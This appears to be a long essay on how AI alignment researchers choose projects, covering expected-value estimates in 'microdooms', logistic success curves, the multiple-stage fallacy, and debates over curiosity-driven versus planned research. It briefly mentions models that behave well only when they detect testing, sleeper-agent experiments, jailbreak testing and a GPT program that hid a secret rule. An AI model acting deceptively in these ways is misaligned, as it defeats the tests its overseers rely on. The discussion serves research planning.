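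*Different senses of alignment by default* has a shorter formula, which multiplies the probability of a world by the value and tractability of an intervention there. This is easier to remember, but it combines many guesses under "value" and "tractability". Two people can agree that a project is fairly tractable when one means that the research will probably work and the other means that companies will probably adopt it.

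The relative reduction can be negative, because some projects increase the risk. A technique might make AI systems more useful and so speed up their development, or reassure people who ought to be worried. The same policy can also help in one world and hurt in another. *Different senses* raises the concern that policies designed for a world where alignment is intractable could be counterproductive in one where it is tractable.

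### A worked example

Every number in this example is invented. Suppose a researcher gives an easy world a probability of 0.5, a medium world 0.3 and a hard world 0.2. The risk of catastrophe is 2 percent in the easy world, 40 percent in the medium one and 95 percent in the hard one, so the overall risk is 32 percent. The researcher is choosing between three projects, each of which helps in only one world. The relative reduction in risk would be 10 percent for the project that helps in the easy world, 5 percent for the medium one and 0.5 percent for the hard one.

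Each project has a one in four chance of success and, if it succeeds, a one in five chance of adoption. Half of the benefit would have happened anyway. Multiplying 0.25 by 0.2 by 0.5 gives 0.025, so on average each project adds one fortieth of its potential benefit.

| Project for the | Probability of that world | Risk there | Relative reduction | Microdooms averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy world | 0.5 | 2% | 10% | 25 |
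| Medium world | 0.3 | 40% | 5% | 150 |
| Hard world | 0.2 | 95% | 0.5% | about 24 |

The medium-world project is best by a wide margin. But suppose a colleague agrees with every other number and gives the easy, medium and hard worlds probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The easy-world project still averts 25 microdooms, while the medium-world project now averts 50 and the hard-world project about 48, so the choice between the last two hardly matters. The hard-world project is better if the hard world is more than about 4.2 times as likely as the medium one, and the colleague's ratio is 4.

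So these two people could agree on what every project would achieve and still choose differently, because their rankings depend on how hard they think alignment is. Arguing more about the projects' details wouldn't help them much.

A harmful side effect would widen the disagreement. Suppose the medium-world technique works by training away visible problems, as Wentworth fears of RLHF, and therefore raises the risk in the hard world by 0.5 percent of its value. If the same multiplier of 0.025 applies to the harm, the researcher's estimate falls from 150 microdooms to about 126, and the colleague's falls from 50 to 2.5. But the harm may not require all the same steps as the benefit. For instance, people can rely on a technique that doesn't work. If the harm is twice as likely as the benefit, the researcher still expects the project to avert about 100 microdooms, while the colleague expects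 it to add about 45.

These totals are much larger than the ones Sherburn's reader thought plausible for one person, because cutting the risk in a whole class of worlds by 5 percent would be closer to the work of a large research programme than to a summer project. For a smaller project, you could divide all the cuts by the same number, and the ranking would stay the same.

### Why middling worlds often count for more

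Yudkowsky's dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017) gives a reason to expect little from nearly hopeless worlds. In it, Amber has invested in a drone company whose head isn't very interested in security. She begs a security expert named Coral to give him some tips, because she thinks raising the chance of a secure system from 0 to 10 percent would do so much good.

Coral replies that effort usually multiplies the odds of success rather than adding percentage points. If the odds against Topaz are 1,000,000 to 1, and some tactful advice makes him five times as likely to succeed, they become 200,000 to 1. His chance still rounds to 0.0 percent. Coral thinks a project starting at 15 percent would be a much better place to look for improvements.

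Multiplying the odds by five raises a 15 percent chance to about 47 percent, a gain of 32 percentage points. For Topaz, it adds only four chances in a million. If humanity's survival were at stake, that would still be four microdooms, or about 32,000 lives in expectation, so "0.0 to 0.0" understates the gain. But the same improvement at 15 percent would be worth about 320,000 microdooms.

A logistic curve describes this pattern. Let x be the logarithm of the odds of success, so that adding to x multiplies the odds. The probability of success is then

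p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

and a small increase in x raises p at a rate of p(1 − p). At p = 0.5 the rate is 0.25, and at p = 0.05 it is 0.0475. A small improvement in the odds is therefore worth about five times as much in a world where survival is a toss-up as in one where it has a 5 percent chance. It is also worth only 0.0475 at p = 0.95, where things will probably go well anyway.

This explains much of the worked example. The three projects cut the risk by very different amounts, but they improve the odds of survival in their own worlds by similar amounts (about 11 percent for the easy world, 9 percent for the medium one and 10 percent for the hard one). The medium-world project does so well because its world lies on the steep part of the curve.

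The curve is an assumption, though, and Coral says only that success often works this way. A year of research may not multiply the odds by the same amount in every world. Some work might do nothing for the odds in a hard world, while a breakthrough there might multiply them by a hundred and raise a 5 percent chance of success to 84 percent. The rate p(1 − p) applies only to small improvements, so someone can accept the curve and still work on hard worlds in the hope of a breakthrough, but they have to say why they expect one.

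### Are there many middling worlds?

The argument for the middle also depends on middling worlds being reasonably likely. Suppose two people each put the chance of survival at 50 percent. One thinks the outcome is a toss-up, so a small improvement in the odds has its full value of 0.25. The other thinks humanity is equally likely to be in an easy world, with a 98 percent chance of survival, or a hard one, with a 2 percent chance. In both of those worlds the value is only 0.0196. The two would give the same answer in a survey, but a small project is worth about 13 times as much on the first view as on the second.

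One commenter on Wentworth's essay objected that it divided a continuous range of difficulty into worlds where iteration works and worlds where it fails. The commenter said there could be worlds in between, where RLHF works only because people researched it well in advance, or where early failures led people to something better.

Wentworth replied that companies iterate without help from alignment researchers, because customers complain and engineers fix bugs. More research on RLHF would therefore matter only if ordinary engineering fell just short of success and the extra research made up the difference, which he thought would take "a really weird accident". He gave nearly all the probability to worlds where iteration fails, and nearly all of the rest to worlds where ordinary engineering is enough.

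The commenter answered that it might still be best to aim at the medium world even if it had a probability of 5 percent. The case for this is stronger the lower the chance of survival in the hard world. Suppose the medium world has a probability of 0.05, the hard world has 0.9, and the other figures are those of the worked example. The medium-world project then averts 25 microdooms and the hard-world project about 107, so Wentworth would be right to work on the hard world. But if the chance of survival in the hard world were only 0.1 percent, the same improvement in the odds would add so little to that chance that the medium-world project would avert about 11 times as many microdooms as the hard-world project.

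A later essay, *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, considers a possible middle case. It starts with an AI system that is somewhat powerful, more or less under control, and fairly willing to accept correction in settings like those it was trained in, and asks whether people could carefully iterate from there to a system that accepts correction everywhere. The writer calls the discussion unsatisfying and thinks that trying to build a superintelligence of this kind would be reckless and would probably fail.

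Anthropic responded to the uncertainty differently, by making it a top priority to learn which kind of scenario we are in. The worked example gives a rough value for this knowledge. If the researcher had to choose now, the best project would avert 150 microdooms. If they first found out for certain which world they were in, they would always pick the right project and avert about 199 on average. Finding out is worth more to the colleague, raising the average from 50 to about 122, because the colleague was almost indifferent between two of the projects.

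Researchers can't be certain which scenario they are in. Anthropic warns that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like the optimistic ones until someone builds very powerful systems, and that signs of them may be sudden and hard to spot. The evidence would then come too late to help anyone choose a project.

### Two ways to go wrong when multiplying

A formula with this many factors leaves plenty of room for error, and people make errors in both directions.

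The chance that every step in a chain works can be small even when each step is plausible, as with Weiss's fifteen-step job-training course. Someone who likes a project tends to miss this, because they check each step, find it plausible and conclude that the whole chain is too. In the worked example, a one in four chance of success and a one in five chance of adoption seem respectable for research, but together with the counterfactual share they leave only one fortieth of the benefit.

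The opposite error is to multiply so many cautious guesses that nothing seems worth doing. *Multiple-Stage Fallacy*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, illustrates it with a forecast that the statistician Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination and gave him at most a 50 percent chance at each, and so at most about 2 percent overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four. If his chance at each of the last two had still been 50 percent, his overall chance would have been 25 percent, but prediction markets put it at 75 percent.

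Silver's low forecast may have been reasonable, since Trump's success surprised many people. His mistake was probably in his estimates for the later stages. Anyone who had watched Trump get through four stages would have learned that he was a stronger candidate than they had thought, and Silver should have estimated the fifth stage as if he had already learned this.

The blogger jefftk (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's diagnosis in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, which includes this mistake and two others. People forget that there may be several routes to the same end, so not every listed stage has to happen. They also prefer moderate probabilities, so you can make almost anything seem unlikely by dividing it into enough stages, and someone who already doubts the conclusion will be tempted to add more stages. Yudkowsky called multiplying stages "a doomed methodology" and said he had never used it.

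That seems too strong. The probability that several things all happen is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Yudkowsky's example of doing this badly was jefftk's estimate of the chance that cryonics works, meaning that people frozen after death could one day be revived. But jefftk had made each guess conditional on the earlier steps going right, and he knew of no other likely route to revival. He also points out that businesses routinely estimate what fraction of visitors will become customers by estimating each step, which he thinks works much better than guessing the total.

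Businesses have plenty of data about each of those steps, but alignment researchers have almost none. The most useful diagnosis for them may come from *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), which claims that multiplying the probabilities of successive stages gives systematically low answers, even when people try to condition each stage on the earlier ones. One cause it gives is that the same habits of mind influence every guess. Someone who expects sudden changes, for example, will think it more likely both that alignment is hard and that AI systems can take over quickly. If the first guess turns out to be too low, the second probably is too, and it is very hard to imagine your own outlook being wrong while you are still using it. The other cause, which the writer considers the biggest factor, involves disagreement. People usually make such an estimate because someone else thinks the outcome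 is likely, so each stage that comes true against their expectations is evidence for that person's view of the world and a reason to trust it more at the next stage. That adjustment is hard to make in advance, because they may not understand the other view well enough to reason from it. The writer was about 75 percent confident in the essay's claims.

Two estimates in *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* show how cautious assumptions compound. The cautious estimate assumes a 1 percent chance that research cuts the risk of extinction by 1 percent, with credit shared among 10,000 researchers and 83 billion years of human life at stake. The median estimate assumes a 50 percent chance of a 5 percent cut, 2,500 researchers and about 500 billion years. No single input differs by more than a factor of 50, but the cautious estimate gives 830 years of life saved per researcher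 and the median gives 5 million, about 6,000 times as many. Even the cautious estimate comes to about 40 years of life for each year of work, so it isn't an argument for giving up.

The formula for microdooms can lead to the same mistakes. It uses a single chance of adoption for all worlds, but developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique in a world where they can see the danger. If the chance of adoption in the medium world is 40 percent instead of 20, the project averts 300 microdooms there. When factors vary like this, the estimate should use separate values for each world and put them inside the sum. It should also include other routes to impact, such as a second team using the result after the intended company has turned it down.

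An error that affects every project equally doesn't change how they compare. If the researcher in the worked example underestimated all three projects' chances of success tenfold, the medium-world project is still the best by the same margin. The number of steps is a more serious problem, because it varies with how carefully someone has described the project. A researcher who follows the advice to be "unreasonably specific" might list twelve steps at 80 percent each, for a total of 7 percent. If the same researcher describes a rival project in four broad steps, also at 80 percent each, the total is 41 percent. That sixfold gap is as large as the one between the best and second-best projects in the worked example, and it comes entirely from how the researcher divided up the stories.

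## The case for following curiosity

The methods described so far all require researchers to say how a project would help before they spend much time on it. Some people think that doing this too early or too often is harmful. The alignment researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that people should spend some of their time thinking about whatever interests them, without having to justify it. In 2023 he presented this argument as an invented dialogue, based on conversations he often had with people new to AI risk.

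The newcomer in the dialogue plans to learn machine learning because it might lead to AGI and they might be able to contribute to a project. Benson-Tilsen asks what has struck them as fun lately, and they remember a video of an octopus swirling strangely. The two wonder whether the octopus was cleaning itself or trying to scare off predators by looking like a large, coordinated group. The newcomer is really into animal behaviour but has stopped thinking about it to make time for machine learning, which worries Benson-Tilsen.

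### Urgent thinking and playful thinking

He distinguishes three kinds of thinking. In "urgent fake thinking", people feel they are working on the problem, but they take in little information, notice no contradictions and make no predictions that could turn out false. Someone who answers familiar questions with arguments from a blog post is usually doing this. In "urgent real thinking", people want the world to go a certain way and work out how to make that happen. In "playful thinking", they follow a thought simply because it has caught their attention.

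Benson-Tilsen counts both backward chaining and forward chaining as urgent real thinking, along with any science that someone does because their plan calls for it. So following curiosity is different from starting with whatever looks promising today, because a researcher who picks a technique because it seems to be working, and expects to find a use for it later, still has a goal in mind.

Benson-Tilsen says he can't fully define playful thinking, so he gives examples. One is the question of why water leaves a V shape on some walls and an A shape on others. Another starts from the mathematical idea of a group, which is roughly a set of transformations where you can undo any transformation and can always follow one with another. He imagines moving a heavy box around. You can undo a move by carrying the box back, but if carrying it a mile exhausts you, you can't carry it one mile northwest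 and then another. These moves are almost a group, and he wonders what other almost-groups look like and whether anyone could classify them.

One reader found it suspiciously convenient that all this fun involved maths and physics, when most people prefer sport, drawing or dancing. Another thought they had learned to enjoy maths and physics as a teenager by reading books about what clever people do. Benson-Tilsen replied that he had meant playful thinking rather than fun in general. He also doubted that physics was more obviously useful for alignment than the other pastimes.

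He thinks that urgent thinking tends to become fake, and that even the real kind tends to squash play. This can happen even when an older colleague advises newcomers to keep plenty of time for other things, if that colleague only gets excited when they describe a plan to save the world.

### What play might do for a researcher

Benson-Tilsen's main claim is that you unconsciously know a lot about what is worth thinking about. You can't get this knowledge by asking yourself for it, so you sometimes have to follow your interest without demanding a reason you could explain to others. He compares it to a programmer's sense of beautiful code, which contains knowledge about good programming that the programmer couldn't put into words.

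Programmers can trust their sense that code is ugly partly because they have spent years dealing with the consequences of ugly code. Alignment researchers get no such training in what prevents catastrophes. A good mathematician may well be able to sense that a problem is deep but not whether it matters for AI risk.

He also gives more than a dozen "highly theoretical" justifications for having fun. The first, which he calls the blatantly obvious central one, is that your life gets worse if you stop yourself from playing. That would be a good reason even if play did nothing for alignment.

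Several of the others are about learning. Benson-Tilsen likes to stare at a mathematical object until it looks unfamiliar, then change it or ask why it has to be that way. He thinks he understands ideas more thoroughly as a result and can use them in more places than if he had only done the textbook exercises. The newcomer objects that it would be faster to get a fairly good understanding of many things. Benson-Tilsen answers that this is like writing a program out of repetitive hacks, which is faster at first but later leaves you unable to understand your own code well enough to change it.

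Play also gives people practice in finding problems, which they don't get from working through someone else's reading list. This matters more in a field like alignment, where researchers haven't agreed on what the problems are. Many important ideas start out half-formed, so people need to play with them for a while before they can say what the ideas are good for.

Another of his reasons is that requiring people to justify everything by its consequences encourages dishonesty. Someone who wants to do a thing for other reasons must either drop it or lie about the consequences. This could explain some of the theories of impact that researchers write after choosing a project.

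His argument about independence applies to the field as a whole. People who follow their own sense of fun think about things others aren't thinking about, and are less likely to share everyone else's mistakes. Suppose 20 researchers each have a 5 percent chance of finding something important (the numbers are invented). If they all rely on the same view of what matters, in the extreme case they succeed or fail together, and the chance that anyone succeeds is 5 percent. If their chances are independent, it is about 64 percent. Even if following curiosity cut each person's independent chance to 1 percent, the chance that at least one succeeds would be about 18 percent.

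The expected number of successes, however, is one in the first two cases but only 0.2 in the third, so the trade is worth making only if the first success is worth much more than the rest. Curious people aren't fully independent either. If they all learned what to find interesting from the same few books, as the reader who had read them as a teenager suspected, they may end up playing with the same things.

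Benson-Tilsen doesn't cite any studies for these claims. Some readers agreed with him based on their own experience. One said that what they had done for fun was largely what made them useful as an alignment researcher, and others described filtering out ideas too early. People whose years of play produced nothing useful probably had less reason to comment. Another reader wrote that they were curious about useful topics and not about useless ones. If so, they don't have to choose between curiosity and usefulness.

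The argument is also hard to turn into a technique. At the end of the dialogue, the newcomer promises to have more fun with maths in order to learn it more deeply, and Benson-Tilsen is dismayed, because you are supposed to have fun for its own sake. He calls his justifications signposts, meant to lead people who justify everything by its effect on AI risk into a different mood, and a researcher who keeps checking whether play is useful hasn't entered that mood.

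### Playing and planning

Benson-Tilsen also says that backward chaining can be good, and so can diving deep into a subject and going fast. He agreed with one reader that some urgent thinking is real and valuable, and that some people are well suited to it. He would think it made sense for someone to decide against a two-year surfing holiday because alignment was too urgent. But he objects when people stop thinking about things they are really curious about because they can't see how those things would help alignment. He hopes that if people felt freer to play, they would put less pressure on their more intense colleagues to slow down.

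So you could accept everything he says and still choose your main project by working backward from catastrophe. You would just stop trying to justify every passing thought. He makes it plausible that many people think worse when they do that, at least in work that depends on new ideas.

Choosing a project is a different kind of decision from spending an afternoon on octopuses, because a project can take a team two years and use a lot of someone else's money. If you are curious about ten problems, his argument doesn't help you choose which one should get the two years. Nor does it help when you and your colleague are curious about different problems. He does say that your thoughts about strategy can inform your taste in what to play with, without having to be the reason you play. This may gradually draw your curiosity toward problems that matter, though it would be hard to tell whether it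 had.

One reply is that many people aren't working as hard as they could. Benson-Tilsen points out that for them, play doesn't have to replace alignment work, because they would put in more effort overall if they had something they wanted to think hard about. This works for an individual with energy to spare, but a research group with a fixed number of computers and salaries still has to choose between the two.

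### Treating puzzles as puzzles

Agent foundations, the theoretical study of what it means to have goals and act on them, has its own case for curiosity. Demski and Garrabrant note in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that the usual models of rational action treat an agent as if it were cleanly separated from its environment. Their *Embedded Agents* (2018) illustrates this with Alexei, who is playing a video game. Because he is outside the game, he can compare his options by imagining what would happen if he pressed each button.

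A robot in the real world is part of what it is trying to understand. Its model of the world has to fit inside the world and include the robot itself. If it can predict its own behaviour, comparing its options requires it to imagine doing things it knows it won't do, and it's not obvious what that means. The series calls this kind of agent Emmy and admits that it can't explain how she evaluates her options, models herself or breaks a problem into parts.

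*Embedded Curiosities*, the conclusion to the series on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) site, explains why the series presents these questions as intellectual puzzles rather than as steps in a plan. When people hear about a research problem as part of a plan, they tend to link it directly to a particular disaster. For example, they might think MIRI expects an AI system to cause trouble by being "too Bayesian", meaning too faithful to the standard theory of updating beliefs on evidence. MIRI doesn't expect that, and it usually isn't trying to make such direct links.

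MIRI's concern is the more general one that people seem to have the wrong basic concepts for thinking about agency, since those concepts don't carry over well to agents that are part of the world. Developers who are still confused about this when they build very powerful systems will be in a bad position. They probably won't resolve the confusion while making systems more capable, because it is possible to build a mind without understanding it, as evolution did by brute-force search.

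This is still a theory of impact, but a very loose one. The essay says that curiosity "isn't the ultimate reason" for choosing these research directions. Most of the researchers come to the area because they worry about AI risk, and curiosity then helps them work by drawing their attention to whatever confuses them. MIRI thinks that someone who considers only practical impact is more likely to accept a shaky assumption, because they want to find something they can rely on quickly. Curiosity encourages them to go back and check it.

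That is a sensible division of labour, and it gives curiosity a narrower role than "work on whatever you like". But it makes the choice of area very important, and the argument for this one has a gap. Developers could be confused about agency and still make safe systems, just as they have made useful language models without a good theory of how they work. Yudkowsky's request for a concrete example, which ended the information-theory project, would also be hard to answer here. MIRI would reply that the request is a mistake when the problem is with basic concepts. This may be true, but someone whose basic concepts were adequate could give the same reply.

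### Could Newton have written a theory of change?

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks and turned to problems that matter more directly for safety. In the comments, Richard Ngo objected to the kind of reasoning behind this decision, including its use of theories of change and its preference for work that produces results within about ten years. He expects such reasoning to steer people away from important scientific contributions, which often come from open-ended curiosity.

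He also argued, in what he called a provocative version of the claim, that for the most important breakthroughs it is nearly impossible to identify a theory of change in advance. Newton or Darwin would have struggled to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world, especially before coming up with the theory. Considering only plans that they expected to work within ten years would have made the prediction even harder.

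The Newton example is hard to dispute, but even if historians found that most great discoveries came from people with no practical aim, this wouldn't tell you how likely a curious person is to make one. Newton's theory could also have succeeded by changing the world in many different ways, while alignment researchers need their work to help with one specific problem. So Ngo's argument is a good reason not to reject a project merely because its usefulness is unclear, but it doesn't help much in choosing among such projects.

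Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, answers the DeepMind team with a different story from the history of science. By 1600, the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, were making lenses for spectacles, which had enormous practical value. In 1609 Galileo ground lenses from their glass and built a telescope that showed distant ships hours before anyone could see them by eye. The Venetian senators doubled his salary. Then he pointed the telescope at the sky, for no practical reason, and saw the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks AI gives people a similar opportunity, because for the first time they have a second example of intelligence and can take it apart.

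A reader named Davi complained that this made Galileo sound idle, when he had long been working on the great questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed and added some context about Copernicus. He said he didn't mean that people should spend all their time on random musings, and that some questions are more important than others. If so, researchers need some way to tell which questions those are. Galileo had a famous dispute to settle and a new instrument that could help settle it. That instrument came from the work of people who had been trying to improve eyesight and sell spyglasses.

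Ngo also criticised many researchers in the wider field, including those working on safety cases and tests of dangerous capabilities, for not even trying to do work that could solve misalignment. He complained that everyone seemed to have given up, and called their outlook "marginalist".

Rohin Shah, who had complained that people work for years without asking how their work leads to the outcome they want, disagreed. He thought the "vast, vast majority of progress in the world" comes from marginal improvements, so anyone who thinks they can succeed that way should generally prefer it. His examples included AI control and monitoring models' written reasoning, and he thought each could prevent a catastrophe. Another commenter didn't expect anything to "solve" alignment, but thought that small steps could reduce the risk a great deal. Massive paradigm shifts might reduce it even more, or might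 just waste a lot of time.

Ngo then withdrew the word "marginalist" because it had conflated two kinds of work he doubted: work that mainly produces evidence to persuade politicians, and engineering, in which people try to make models better aligned without understanding them deeply. He wanted more science, meaning work that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and, if it succeeded, would let people know in advance that it had. Shah pointed out that "engineering" in this sense includes much of what most people call science.

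Their disagreement was really about alignment itself. Ngo puts the chance of catastrophe below 50 percent, which surprised Shah. Shah argued that if the outcome is that uncertain, we are probably on the steep part of the logistic curve, where many ordinary improvements should help. He could think of exceptions, such as believing there is a 70 percent chance that we live in a world almost sure to go well and a 30 percent chance that we live in one almost sure to go badly, but he thought few people held such a view.

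Ngo didn't adopt any of these exceptions. He said that people's contributions are robustly positive only if they are trying to do something principled, and that engineering can easily do harm. Agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability were about the only parts of the field that seemed robustly good to him. Shah replied that almost any action could turn out to be harmful, even donating to a malaria charity, but that he expects engineering work as a whole to reduce the risk substantially. If Shah is right, the field can make good progress without a Newton, and it loses less when people choose projects by their likely impact.

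In its post, the DeepMind team accepted that undirected exploration might produce the most important insights, and thought some fraction of the field should do it. But it expected that too many researchers already chose such work because they found it appealing. The team's advice is about what the next researcher should do, so you could agree with Ngo about how breakthroughs happen and still follow the advice, if you believed that enough people were already looking for breakthroughs. The team admitted that it was hard to tell how crowded the most ambitious work was.

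### Can curiosity do harm?

Another commenter accepted Ngo's description of how discoveries happen but worried about the harm curiosity can do. The commenter suggested that curiosity was probably the main driver of AI progress until commercial motives took over in recent years, so it helped create the danger that alignment researchers are now trying to reduce. The commenter had mostly followed curiosity too, and felt lucky that it was perhaps better aligned with what is good than most people's. But the commenter thought some of those interests, such as early cryptocurrency, might have done more harm than good.

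The commenter hesitated to recommend curiosity even to safety researchers, because of "illegible" problems. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy* describes these as crucial issues that almost nobody is aware of. Suppose a company won't release an AI system while it sees a serious problem. If researchers solve that problem, the company releases the system sooner, which leaves less time to deal with the problems it hasn't noticed. A safety researcher who works on an interesting and well-known problem could therefore make things worse. *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* argues that making the unnoticed problems visible matters more than working directly on either kind.

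This argument also counts against careful planners, since many of them work on problems that companies can already see. It may even favour some kinds of curiosity. Someone who explores odd questions seems more likely to notice a problem that nobody else has noticed than someone working through a list of known ones, though they would still have to recognise that it mattered and tell people about it.

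Ngo answered that AI researchers in the first few decades were trying to understand cognition, and that the rise of deep learning can be seen as setting this goal aside to pursue scores that are easier to measure. On this account, the field became dangerous when it stopped being curious in the right way. Ngo admitted that it's easy to make a theory like this fit events after the fact, and suggested checking whether many researchers held back from deep learning because it gave them no insight into cognition. He suspected they did but hadn't looked it up. Even if they did, the people who built ever larger networks may have been curious about something else, such as what the networks would be able to do.

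The two also disagreed about whether people can do better by reasoning about consequences. The commenter thought the world changes too fast for intuition to produce good strategies reliably, so people need a lot of explicit reasoning. Ngo asked for cases where such reasoning had gone well. The commenter offered a few, including the game theory of nuclear deterrence and the influence of economics on policy, but said good examples were hard to find because humans are so bad at such reasoning. Ngo replied that if people are very bad at something, they should look for strategies that don't require much of it.

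Researchers may not need to plan every step, but some consequences are too large to leave to intuition. If curious researchers discovered something fundamental about intelligence, other people could use it to build more capable systems. The researcher who planned to assist Orthogonal had a similar fear and kept any interesting ideas about steering AI systems private. Someone who picks a problem purely for fun may not need a theory of impact to solve it, but they should probably have one before they publish the answer.

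## The case for starting from what can be done now

In his 2024 interview, Perez said he chooses projects by both backward chaining, which he called "top-down", and forward chaining, which he called "bottom-up". When he works bottom-up, he notices that a technique seems to work, or that a model does something interesting, and follows it up with only a rough idea of how it relates to safety.

He often uses both approaches in one project. His team chose to work on adversarial robustness, which means making models hard to trick into misbehaving, for a top-down reason: he expected such tricks to cause serious harm fairly soon. But the team had no equally good reason to prefer any one defence, whether training the model to resist, monitoring it during use, or looking for signs of trouble inside the network. So they experimented, and sometimes the results gave them a clear reason to switch.

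### What you can learn in a day

Perez argues that a researcher can start working on a direction before knowing whether it matters, partly because trying it can take so little time. If a test takes a few messages to a model, or a couple of hours, the researcher loses very little when the direction turns out to be unimportant.

Perez also thinks that a quick experiment can help people judge how important a problem is. Researchers want to know whether models can tell when someone is training or testing them, because a model that can tell might behave well only then. Perez knew that people worried about this, but he had never ranked it against other problems. Experts find it hard to say in the abstract whether tests for this ability are worth developing, because so much depends on the details. Perez tried a question on the models and got an interesting response, which gave him something specific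 to discuss. He typically writes up a day's experiments with a note on why they might matter, sends this to colleagues, and uses their comments to decide whether to continue.

A day of experiments can show that a question is answerable, but Perez or the people who read his write-up still have to judge whether the answer would change how anyone builds AI. He says he doesn't have particularly strong intuitions about alignment, and that it helps to work among people who are drawn to important problems. His method is quick partly because other people have already done some of the backward reasoning.

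Perez thinks this is often enough because many areas of alignment are "empirically bottlenecked". People have discussed them for a long time, but nobody has turned the discussion into an experiment. For a completely new kind of work, he would spend longer thinking about what problem it solves.

The approach works best when there are many easy questions that nobody has tried to answer. When OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was new, few alignment researchers worked on language models. Perez spent a day or two checking whether a model could learn from written comments on its answers, and the results led to a paper on training models this way. He expects more easy questions whenever a new generation of models is clearly more capable or models gain a new ability, such as running code, and he encourages his collaborators to play with each new generation or ability.

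This advantage shrinks as people answer the easy questions. It also shrinks when companies have to solve particular safety problems before they can responsibly build the next model, because the order of the work then matters. In 2024, Perez already thought the field was starting to reach that point.

### The model-written evaluations

His most detailed example began with a plan to test whether models would say they seek power or have other undesirable traits. He needed a lot of test questions, so he wrote some by hand and sent them to Surge, a company whose workers wrote more. The workers were good at this, but each round took about a week, and the task was harder than he had expected. He was spending about a fifth of his time on it while concentrating on another project.

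One Friday he told his collaborators that he would get language models to write the evaluations over the weekend. By the end of it he had working evaluations and could produce them by the hundred. His other project had some results, but these were so much more promising that he switched.

The goal stayed the same over that weekend, but his estimate of how much he could get done changed, and that was enough to change which project deserved his time. Someone working backward from catastrophe could have listed "write good test questions" as a step, but they wouldn't have learned from the list that it could take a weekend instead of months. Any estimate of a project's impact includes the chance that the research succeeds, and trying the research is sometimes the easiest way to estimate that chance.

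The goal also changed in an earlier project. As an intern at DeepMind, Perez wanted hard questions with unknown answers to test methods such as debate. He searched through real Google queries but found them too factual. A colleague suggested asking a language model for questions and sent him some excellent ones right after their meeting. The team changed direction that week and eventually wrote a paper on using language models to find failures in other language models. This was a different problem from the one they started with, and you can't judge which mattered more by how easy the new one was to solve.

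Perez picked these examples to illustrate changes of direction that went well. They can't tell you how many promising weekends lead nowhere.

### Warning signs

Perez is wary of experiments that take more than a day, because he can't run them overnight and plan the next one in the morning, and he is warier of those that take more than a week. He also regards a month of preparation before the first result as a red flag, though he allows exceptions such as RLHF, which plausibly took skilled people at OpenAI many months to get working and which he thinks may have been worth the time. Usually, though, a slow start is a reason to look for a simpler experiment that would teach you almost as much.

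He finds other problems by writing a two-page plan and sending it to people whose judgement he respects. The most useful reply is often that the project wouldn't matter much even if it succeeded completely. This tests the project's theory of impact after he has the idea but before he has put much work into it.

It is harder to tell when to drop a project that makes slow progress but never produces a clear result. Continuing always looks useful compared with doing nothing, so Perez compares the project with the best alternative he knows of. He also finds it emotionally easier to quit this way, because he is leaving for something more exciting instead of admitting failure.

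In his *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024), Perez recommends trying the cheapest version of an idea first:

1. Send 10 to 100 messages to various models.
2. Add a few examples of the behaviour you want to the prompt, then many more.
3. Sample many answers and keep the best.
4. Fine-tune a model.
5. Use reinforcement learning, generally as a last resort.

He thinks that such careful choices can yield at least ten times as much information per unit of time. He treats project selection as a separate subject there, but choosing projects bottom-up is practical only if the first tests take little effort. In a later guide, *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows*, Hughes and Perez call this early stage "de-risk mode" and advise people to write careful, maintainable code only once an idea looks feasible. Perez does about 75 percent of his work in de-risk mode. For one method of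 getting past models' safety training, the first test took about 50 lines of code.

Some questions can't be tested quickly. Before the sleeper-agents project, Perez's colleague Evan Hubinger spent a week thinking about which kinds of misbehaving model would be worth building. No experiment could have settled this, because the researchers were unsure what they wanted to demonstrate. Perez says people should rely less on experiments in conceptual work like this, including AI control.

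### Importance isn't enough

Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist who spent a year at OpenAI working on AI safety, has a more general argument for starting where progress is possible. He told Filan (2023) that even the most important problem in the world needs a research programme. To make progress, scientists need something outside themselves to show them when they are wrong, either a clear mathematical theory or experimental data. Quantum computing had theory long before it had interesting experiments, while deep learning has had enormous amounts of data but very little theory. In Aaronson's view, alignment had neither for decades, so he kept his distance. He became interested when systems like GPT gave researchers real misuse to study, such as students getting a model to do their homework.

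It isn't obvious how work on cheating would help with superintelligence. Aaronson compares the situation to P versus NP, the open question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Nobody knows how far off an answer is, but researchers have solved many problems that, as far as he can tell, anyone would have to solve first. Similarly, he doesn't see how developers could align something much smarter than people if they can't stop GPT from giving advice on making bombs.

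This is a good reason to worry if developers fail at the easier task, but a weaker reason to think that success brings them closer to solving the harder one. Success would do so only if the dangers of present systems lead fairly continuously to the later ones, and Aaronson thinks they do. He expects AI systems to attempt deception badly before they do it well, and describes a case in which GPT had to write a sorting program that secretly treated the number five differently. It revealed the secret by naming the relevant condition "not five". He agrees that "it sounds like we're doomed" if systems instead go straight from harmless to secretly plotting.

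Aaronson is betting that deception will develop gradually rather than in a sudden jump. He finds the gradual scenario more plausible and also more productive to work on. These are separate reasons, and how productive a scenario is to work on shouldn't make anyone more confident that it will happen.

In *Reform AI Alignment* (2022), Aaronson called research on existing systems "one of the only ways" to learn which safety ideas are promising. In the comments, Daniel Kokotajlo agreed that such feedback is scarce and that people have a terrible record of solving problems without it. But he asked how, concretely, studying the failures of the image generator DALL-E would show which methods could align an AGI that might be deceptive. Wentworth raises the same worry about the whole field in his streetlight argument. Another reader suggested that work on existing systems could instead help by making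 safety techniques standard across the industry before dangerous systems arrive. This is a more practical route to impact, but the techniques would still have to work on the later systems.

### Would someone else have done it anyway?

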